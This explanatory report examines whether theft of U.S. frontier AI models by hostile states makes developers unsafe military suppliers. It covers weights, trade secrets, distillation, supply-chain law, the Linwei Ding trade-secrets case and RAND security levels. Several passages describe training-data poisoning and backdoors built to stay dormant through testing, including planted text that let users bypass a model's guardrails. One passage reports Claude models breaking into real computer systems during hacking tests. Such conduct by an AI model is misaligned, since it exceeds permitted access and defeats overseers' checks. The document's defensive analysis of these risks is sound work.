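# Theft of U.S. frontier AI models by hostile states, and whether the developers' products are secure enough for military use

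## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and what the law means by a supply-chain risk

U.S. officials and American AI companies say that hostile states, China above all, steal language-model technology from American developers. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused companies based in China of training their own models on the answers of leading American ones (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the warning concerned six firms and four model families: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

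Some of these developers also supply the military. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025). Some people therefore infer that a developer who cannot keep thieves out is an unsafe supplier to the armed forces. This inference treats a theft from the developer as evidence of a defect in the product the military uses. Whether it is correct depends on what the thief took and on what U.S. procurement law counts as a danger.

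### Three kinds of loss

Claude and its main rivals are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. To make one, a developer collects an enormous amount of text and other data and uses thousands of chips to run a training program on it. The program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. Further training shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of computing, data and engineering at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights contain everything the model has learned, and they are stored as ordinary computer files, which anyone with access can copy.

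Ordinary customers never hold those files. They send a prompt over the internet to servers that run the model and return a reply. Under its arrangement with the Pentagon, however, Anthropic gives a copy of a model to the department or one of its main contractors, and that copy runs inside a government network.

The weights are the most valuable thing a thief could take. Whoever has them can run the model without its developer's knowledge, and can retrain it. *AI Security Priorities* warns that many of a public model's safeguards are trained into the weights, so a thief could strip them out and pass the altered model on. A state that stole the weights could also wipe out a technological lead of years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, compares stolen weights with open-weight models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to download.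 The dangers are similar, but closed models are on average more capable, and a thief has none of a company's legal, commercial or reputational reasons for caution. The same review found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

Trade secrets are a developer's confidential designs, code and methods, such as how it filters its data or keeps thousands of chips working on a single training run. They spare a thief the trial and error of finding out what works, but the thief still needs chips, data, engineers and money to train a model. A good method may stay useful for several generations of models, long after stolen weights have fallen behind.

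A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without entering the developer's network, by sending the model many prompts and training another model on the replies. This is called distillation, and developers use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. It is unauthorised when it breaks the developer's terms or gets round its limits on access. The copier ends up with a different model that has its own weights and can do part of what the original does, while the original weights stay on the developer's servers.

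People use "model theft" for all of this, which causes confusion. Taking weights or secret methods is theft in the narrow sense. Calling unauthorised distillation theft is more open to dispute, because the developer's own service provides the answers and the copier may have done no more than breach a contract. A headline about Chinese companies "stealing" Claude can be accurate in the broad sense even if nobody outside Anthropic has seen the model's weights.

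### Confidentiality and integrity

Security specialists distinguish two properties that the word "secure" can refer to. A system has confidentiality if nobody unauthorised can read or copy it, and integrity if nobody unauthorised has altered it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies both to AI models, along with availability, which means that the system works when its users need it. The paper gives the theft of weights as an example of a threat to confidentiality. Its example of a threat to integrity is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and can trigger later.

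If a spy copies a model's weights from a developer's server, their confidentiality is permanently lost, but the copies on the server and in the Pentagon's network are unchanged and work as before. A spy who instead alters the weights before delivery, without copying them, could make the model write faulty code whenever a certain contractor's name appears. The military would then have a tool that works against it, even though the developer had lost no secrets to a competitor.

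An attacker can compromise a model's integrity without stealing anything. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that later became training data for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. The planted text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Those models are small compared with frontier models, but the number of documents needed did not grow with model size.

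The two properties are not completely separate, and the case for treating a robbed developer as a weak link rests on the connections between them. An intruder who can read the weights may also be able to change them. A thief with an identical copy can practise attacks on it in private before trying them on the original. Stolen methods can also help an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne open with an invented scenario, set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives trick engineers at an AI company into giving up their passwords, work out how the company filters its training data, and then fill public code repositories with poisoned text that the filters will let through. The company's next coding model puts exploitable bugs into American software, so the theft of a trade secret leads to a loss of integrity. In each of these routes, though, the attacker has to do something more after the theft.

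The risk from a break-in also depends on when it happens. According to evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a Claude model does not change once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new one to replace it, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. This account comes from Anthropic's head of public-sector business, who has an interest in the matter, but the government did not rebut it. If it is right, a thief who breaks into Anthropic today cannot use that access to change a model the Pentagon is already running, but could tamper with the next one. Testing gives some protection, although Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker can design a backdoor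 to stay dormant until several triggers appear together, which may never happen in a test.

### Two legal definitions

Congress has written two definitions of "supply chain risk" that the Pentagon can use to exclude a supplier. The first, in section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*), applies only to the Pentagon. The second, in section 4713 of title 41, applies to executive agencies generally, including the Pentagon.

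| | 10 U.S.C. 3252(d)(4) | 41 U.S.C. 4713(k)(6) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| At what stage | From design to maintenance | From design to disposal and retirement |
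| To what product | National security systems | Information technology and telecommunications in general, including cloud services |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's working | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's working, or the information on it |

The national security systems in the left-hand column are those used for intelligence, codes and ciphers, command of forces, weapons and similar missions. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* explains that payroll and other routine office systems are not included. Under either law, an official must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress. Section 4713 also entitles the supplier to notice and 30 days to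 reply before the decision, except in urgent cases.

Only section 4713 mentions extracting data, and its definition ties the extraction to spying on, disrupting or manipulating something the government uses. A spy who pulls soldiers' prompts out of a cloud service that the Pentagon has bought is plainly extracting data in order to surveil. The definition fits less clearly when a company copies a developer's weights to build a competing product, because the company has none of those aims. A lawyer could reply that the weights are themselves information stored on a product the government buys, and the text leaves some room for that argument. It leaves less room in the case of distillation, because the copier takes only answers to its own questions.

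Section 3252 is narrower and concerns tampering. The Pentagon's power under it extends to components whose "loss of integrity" could create a supply-chain risk in a larger system, and the section has no matching phrase about loss of confidentiality. The California court read the definition as aimed at "covert acts or hacks". Nothing in the wording, however, requires the adversary to be the supplier. If a foreign intelligence service broke into an honest American developer and planted a backdoor in a model bound for the Pentagon, the definition would seem to cover it. A developer's weak security can therefore matter under section 3252 if it creates a risk of tampering, but proof that someone copied the model does not settle whether that risk exists.

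The history of section 3252 supports the same conclusion. In December 2009 the Secretary of Defense reported to Congress that the globalisation of the information technology industry had left military networks more open to attack. In response, the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee (2010), concerned about "counterfeit or malicious code" and other defects that suppliers might introduce, adopted a definition that the Pentagon had recommended. The committee named no company in explaining the provision. Congress passed a revised version as section 806 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2011, set to expire after three years (Wifcon, *Requirements for Information Relating to Supply Chain Risk*). It added the provision to title 10 in August 2018, and the current text has no expiry date. The definition has kept almost the same wording, but the procedure has become looser. Until December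 2024 the law also required a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence chief. It now requires only consultation with procurement or other relevant officials.

Section 4713 became law in December 2018 as part of the *SECURE Technology Act*. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill behind it, *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018* (2018), names the suppliers that legislators had in mind. One was Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow company whose anti-virus software has broad access to the files on any computer that runs it. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products, citing ties between some of the company's officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let the state compel the company's help. The others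 were Huawei and ZTE, two telecommunications equipment makers from Shenzhen, which the U.S. government believed Beijing could use for spying or disruption. Congress had already banned all three by name from federal systems, Kaspersky in 2017 and the two Chinese firms in August 2018, and it wanted a general procedure for future cases.

In all three cases, officials feared that a hostile government would use the supplier, with or without its consent, to get into American systems. When a Chinese company steals from an American developer, the supplier is the victim, and technology flows out of American systems. The committee did list confidentiality as a concern, quoting a study that warned of products modified to "compromise the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a federal system, but the secrets at risk there are the government's. A developer's loss of its own secrets is a different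 harm, though a serious one for the company and perhaps for the country's technological lead.

### Four questions for each case

Four questions show how much a reported theft has to do with the safety of the military's models.

- What did the thief take? Weights, trade secrets and copied abilities give an attacker very different powers, and news reports often blur them.
- Who took it? It may have been an employee, a company or an intelligence service. Section 3252 speaks of an adversary, so the answer has legal weight there, and rather less under section 4713, where any person will do.
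- How firmly does the evidence tie a state to the act? A company's being in China does not show that the Chinese government ordered the copying or received the results. A jury's verdict, an intelligence agency's public statement and a developer's own account of its traffic are also different grades of proof.
- Did the copy that the military runs become less trustworthy? This takes evidence that someone altered the model or the data behind it, or that the stolen material makes an attack on the deployed copy easier in practice.

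## The Google engineer prosecuted for taking AI secrets to China

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who wrote software for Google's data centres, copied more than a thousand confidential files while secretly working with start-ups in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of theft of trade secrets and of economic espionage, which under U.S. law means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. In August the judge threw out all the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew this. The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing. The files were design documents and contained no model weights, and prosecutors did not accuse him of altering any Google model or software.

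### What Ding took and how he took it

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI supercomputers, data centres full of linked chips that train and run large models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the secrets into seven categories. Three cover tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs: the workings of the chip's main components, the machines that house it, and the software that lets the chips communicate and divides the work among them. Two cover the machines and software for graphics processing units (GPUs), which Google buys from another company. The last two cover a custom network card, the SmartNIC, and its software. A competitor with all seven categories would know a great deal about joining thousands of chips into a single machine.

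Ding's job gave him legitimate access to information about the data centres. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, he copied text from internal documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored and logged certain data transfers, but copying the text into Notes first helped Ding avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trial concerned just over 100 documents.

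In June 2022, a few weeks after the first upload, the head of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, and met investors there on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He had also applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, and one of its affiliates later agreed to take a 7 per cent stake in Zhisuan. In a document he sent to colleagues that November, Zhisuan cited its experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

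Google noticed a problem only in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account during a trip to China. He told an investigator he wanted evidence of his own work and had no intention of leaving Google. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. On 29 December, three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The company then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this. FBI agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

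### What prosecutors had to prove

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2025, a new indictment charged him with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret (U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*). On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury took three hours to find him guilty on all fourteen counts (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026)).

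The two crimes differ mainly in the intent that prosecutors must prove. For theft of trade secrets, they must prove that the defendant meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. For economic espionage, they must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality". According to *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, the law firm Sidley's commentary on another prosecution, a foreign instrumentality includes any entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates, so a state-owned company can qualify. The maximum prison term is ten years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of economic espionage.

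In 2025, Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges. His lawyers argued that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported. The statute requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and the benefit to the foreign government may be strategic or reputational as well as economic. A conviction for economic espionage therefore does not establish that a foreign government ordered a theft or received anything from it. But Chhabria held that prosecutors had to prove Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, "not solely China as a country or Ding's own economic interests".

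### The evidence of a link to the Chinese state

Prosecutors relied on what Ding wrote and planned in the last months of 2023. In November he circulated a presentation for investors that cited the Chinese government's AI policies. In December he prepared an application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, one of several that offer salaries, research money or laboratory space to people who bring knowledge from abroad. He wrote that his product would help China reach an international level of computing power. An internal Zhisuan memo from the same month listed government agencies and universities as intended customers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the jury also heard that Ding intended to assist two entities controlled by the Chinese government with an AI supercomputer and collaborate with them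 on custom chips.

None of this shows that the Chinese state directed Ding. The indictment does not allege that a Chinese official asked for, paid for or received the files. The talent programme is the closest thing to official encouragement, but Ding applied to it more than a year after he started copying the files.

Ding's lawyers disputed that the documents were trade secrets, and told the jury in closing that there was no evidence he meant to use them for his start-up or for the Chinese government. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), his lawyer Grant Fondo argued that Ding had spent many months planning things he never carried out. The jury rejected this defence entirely. Chhabria agreed with the jury about the theft but came to doubt the espionage verdicts, largely because of the dates. Prosecutors said the theft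 ran from May 2022 to April 2023, but their evidence that Ding meant to work with state bodies began in September 2023.

At a hearing after the trial, prosecutors replied that Ding could have had a partnership with state bodies in mind from the start. They also argued that when he downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer in December 2023, he was continuing the same crime. Chhabria answered that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never asked the jury to treat the download as a theft. On 20 August 2026 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. He found that by late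 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

The ruling concerns what prosecutors proved, and they fell short partly because of how they presented the case. If they had charged the December download as a separate theft, they would have closed the time gap, though they might still have lost, given how Chhabria described Ding's motive. The case is now good evidence that an insider can steal an AI developer's secrets for a Chinese business, but it does little to show that the Chinese government is behind such thefts.

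On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000.

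On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment vehicles. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the law behind the sanctions covers foreign parties that engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. It does not require a foreign government's involvement, so the sanctions do not establish the government link that the court found unproven.

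### Other insiders, with and without a foreign state

Engineers also take secrets to domestic competitors. In August 2020 another San Francisco judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets as he left for Uber (Rosenblatt (2020), in *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*). His sentence was 50% longer than Ding's, in a case about commercial rivalry. Google was about as exposed to a departing engineer in one case as in the other, wherever the files went.

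Someone who steals secrets to start a private business can still be convicted of economic espionage. A jury in western New York convicted Ji Wang, a fibre laser specialist, of that crime for stealing defence research from his employer and trying to use it to start a company in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*. Wang's aim resembles Ding's, but the secrets he stole came from military research, so they are more directly relevant to the armed forces than designs for a commercial data centre.

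Prosecutors have also failed against a defendant with a much clearer tie to Beijing than Ding had. The Chinese government owns the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, which U.S. authorities indicted in 2018. Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* reported that a judge in the federal district where Ding was prosecuted acquitted the company of economic espionage after a trial without a jury. Her one-page order gave no substantive reasons, so the case offers little guidance on what counts as economic espionage.

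### Foreign employees as a security risk

The Pentagon has cited Anthropic's foreign employees as a reason to distrust the company, and Ding's case seems at first to support that argument. A foreign government can offer its citizens abroad money and status, as China does through its talent programmes, and can put pressure on relatives within its reach. An employee who can return to their home country is also harder to prosecute. Ding might have been in Beijing if the FBI had searched his house two days later.

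Citizenship is still a crude way to identify who will steal. Chenguang Gong, a southern California engineer with U.S. and Chinese citizenship, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer and pleaded guilty to stealing technology that the U.S. government uses to detect nuclear missile launches. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A rule against foreign nationals would not have kept him out, and it would not stop an engineer like Levandowski, who was moving to a rival company in the same country.

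A handful of prosecutions also cannot show how much nationality adds to the risk. That would require knowing how many foreign and American employees have similar access, and how often people in each group steal. Court records give a skewed picture because prosecutors choose where to look. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that the government would not have brought Ding's case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The Justice Department's earlier China Initiative, since disbanded, was meant to combat corporate espionage, but many of its cases against scientists alleged only that they had concealed ties to Chinese institutions, as AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported. A judge acquitted one researcher, Hu, whom prosecutors had accused of defrauding NASA by not disclosing such a tie.

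Security clearances would reduce some of the danger. The government investigates an applicant's finances and foreign contacts before granting a clearance, and with rare exceptions only American citizens can hold one. Requiring clearances makes sense for the people who install and maintain a model inside a classified network, but it is much harder to require them for everyone who helps build the model. Investigators also cannot predict that a trusted employee will receive a tempting job offer three years later, as Ding did.

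Sufficiently strict limits on access work regardless of an employee's nationality. Google restricted the categories of information that Ding stole to staff whose duties related to them, but his duties did. It automatically limited the network access of employees who travelled to China, yet he uploaded files from there in December 2023. Google's logs contained traces of his earlier uploads, but nobody acted on them until he had resigned. Tighter rules on personal cloud accounts, or an alarm for bulk copying into any application, would have been more likely to stop him than asking about his nationality.

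For the military, an insider who can change a model or the data that goes into it is a more serious threat than one who steals secrets. Ding wrote software for the machines that train Google's models, so an engineer in his position who wanted to cause damage might have had an opportunity. Developers can protect against this by having a second person review each change and by recording who made it, and both measures work equally well against a disloyal American.

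All the leading American developers recruit researchers and engineers from abroad, including China. If having such employees were enough to make a supplier unsafe, the Pentagon would have to exclude Google, OpenAI and xAI along with Anthropic. Showing that one developer is a greater risk than another requires more specific evidence, such as how many people at each company can alter the weights of a model bound for the military, and who checks their work.

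## How well developers guard model weights against a state

A state that copied a frontier model's weights would need only enough chips to run them, whereas a thief with designs, like those Linwei Ding took, would still have to turn them into a working model. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that no developer could yet hold off a capable state that made stealing weights a top priority. Anthropic still does not promise to withstand such an attack in its published commitments.

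### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including national-security officials, security staff at frontier AI companies and specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights and sorted them into nine groups. Four groups are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, using stolen or guessed passwords, defeating the system that controls access, and bypassing the defences, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights. A fifth covers weaknesses specific to AI systems, and RAND includes distillation in it. The other four are eavesdropping and reaching machines that have no internet connection; physical entry, up to an armed break-in; attacks through suppliers; and bribing, blackmailing or planting employees, which can work even against a company with excellent software defences.

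RAND also divided attackers into five classes by the skill and resources behind a single operation, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor log-in, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
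| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for access, restricted software for handling weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

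The most capable states appear in both of the last two rows. RAND estimated that they can mount a standard operation more than a hundred times a year, but a top-priority one only rarely. A developer's exposure therefore depends on which government wants its model and how high a priority the theft is.

RAND thought that reaching SL5 would probably require help from national-security agencies, and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. These are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed most about states. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously obstruct a state's top-priority operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

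The levels measure protection against theft. RAND deliberately left threats to integrity, such as the poisoning of training data, out of the study. Some measures against theft also hinder sabotage, such as requiring several people to approve access.

RAND has since applied the same scheme to developers' secret methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which lists 44 routes of attack. The paper explains that methods are harder to guard than weights because they are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. In May 2026, two years after RAND named the top level for weights, specialists were still working out its detailed requirements, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version.

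### How a limit on outgoing data slows a thief

Frontier models are very large files, so a developer can slow their theft by capping outgoing traffic. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief could copy it overnight, in about 4.4 hours. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes about 18.5 days.

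The cap may have little effect on honest users, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Ten megabits per second can carry roughly 200,000 words of English text, enough to send 5,000 replies at once, each at 40 words a second. A popular service would need many times that, and more again for images. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about the cap. Some called it extremely useful, with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

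Some of the arithmetic supports the sceptics. A thief who controls a machine inside the network could first compress the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, which would cut the transfer from 18.5 days to 4.6. A patient thief may not need to compress them. According to RAND, most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, and a year is almost twenty times as long as the uncompressed transfer takes. To make that transfer last a year, the developer would have to lower the cap to about half a megabit per second.

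A cap is therefore most useful alongside an alarm that someone responds to, which Google lacked in Ding's case. A cap also can't stop an employee from carrying a storage drive out of the building, so RAND's higher security levels require keeping personal devices away from the weights.

When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced that it was limiting outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights. It expected the limits eventually to make it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. These limits do not protect copies held elsewhere. RAND counts a model that another organisation runs on its own premises as a separate environment to defend, and the Pentagon runs its copy of Claude this way. If the network around that copy is weak, a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights from there.

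### What developers promise

Anthropic sets out its commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023. Under the May 2025 version, models with certain dangerous abilities had to meet a security standard called ASL-3. To meet it, Anthropic wrote, a model had to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal its weights. The standard covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not states that specifically targeted Anthropic.

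Anthropic narrowed the standard further that month. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. According to Anthropic's record of changes, the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore did not cover an employee recruited by a foreign government, even though RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger.

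In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of substantial security controls, many of them already in place and the rest planned. Staff would need a colleague's approval to access model weights, and that access would be temporary. Researchers would have tools that let them work without handling the weights directly. Anthropic also planned to set out fake weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices.

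Practice across the industry is harder to judge, because outsiders have to estimate the companies' security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, an outside specialist said these levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". The specialist also said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which RAND's second-lowest security level, SL2, forbids.

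Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the previous version committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that some protections make sense only if its competitors adopt them too, because if a careful company stops to build defences while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development.

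The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, accordingly separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its most demanding recommendation on theft applies to developers of models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or greatly accelerate AI progress. They should make a strong argument that stolen weights would not significantly help anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require "security roughly in line with RAND SL4", but does not commit to reaching that level on its own. It plans to fund ambitious research on defence against the world's best-resourced attackers, log all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats. It had launched the research projects by April 2026.

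SL4 looks low for this purpose, even as a recommendation. RAND designed it to stop most standard operations by states, but a model able to do the work of a leading laboratory's research staff would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious when the concern is the overall danger from AI, but it is less reassuring to a military customer, because weak security at a competitor does not make Claude's weights harder to steal.

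Other developers have set similar limits. In August 2025 xAI wrote that its security could stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended security levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's abilities, with the highest for models that could automate AI research. In 2026 OpenAI could no longer rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI wrote that it had responded by expanding its tests of safeguards and security controls to make them "appropriate for a deployment of these capabilities". A company could meet that standard and still be unable to withstand a determined state.

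Developers can also respond to danger by delaying a model's release. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A delay keeps the model from customers who might misuse it, but it does much less to prevent theft, because the weights exist as soon as training ends and can be stolen before the launch.

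### Known breaches, and thefts that nobody has reported

In the best-known intrusion at a frontier developer, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest technology, the New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

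OpenAI lost confidential information about its methods, but there is no report that anyone altered a model. The company formed its view of the hacker's identity without the FBI's help. As the forum breach shows, methods are hard to guard because engineers have to discuss their work, and an intruder who reads the discussion can learn from it without access to the weights.

Weights have leaked from other companies. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023 after Meta had shared it with outside researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. No state had a known part in either leak. Both models leaked through people the developer had trusted with a copy,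 so a developer that shares its weights also relies on the recipient's security.

An older case shows how intruders who steal from a company may also be able to tamper with its products. In Operation Aurora, a series of attacks that Google disclosed in January 2010 and said had originated in China, intruders stole trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies. According to press reports cited by RAND, the hackers could alter source code as well as read it. That ability is not evidence that they altered any, but after such a break-in a company has to check its products for tampering as well as determine what was stolen.

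More recent incidents involved other kinds of failure. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics company it used, had obtained the names and e-mail addresses of some of OpenAI's business customers. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave the models access to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls the incidents partly "a failure of operational security". The intrusions went outwards from the tests and were not thefts of weights, but they show that a contractor's faulty configuration can defeat a developer's precautions. RAND lists faulty configuration among the ways to reach weights.

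None of these cases is a confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no confirmed theft of such weights by anyone up to December 2025. The accusation that American agencies made in September 2026 was about distillation.

The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may notice nothing. A company that does notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year, and an intelligence agency that detects the theft may prefer not to reveal how it did so. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

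A developer's clean public record is some evidence against theft on a large scale. If a state had passed stolen weights to several companies, more people would know the secret, and somebody might recognise the model's behaviour in a rival product. Chinese companies would also have less reason to copy American models by training their own models on the American models' answers. But an intelligence service that kept a stolen model to itself would leave none of these signs. A clean record is therefore compatible with good security, with poor detection, and with a theft that the developer's government knows about and has not announced.

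### How AI has made intrusion cheaper

RAND based its levels on the assumption that skilled attackers are scarce, but that assumption has weakened quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

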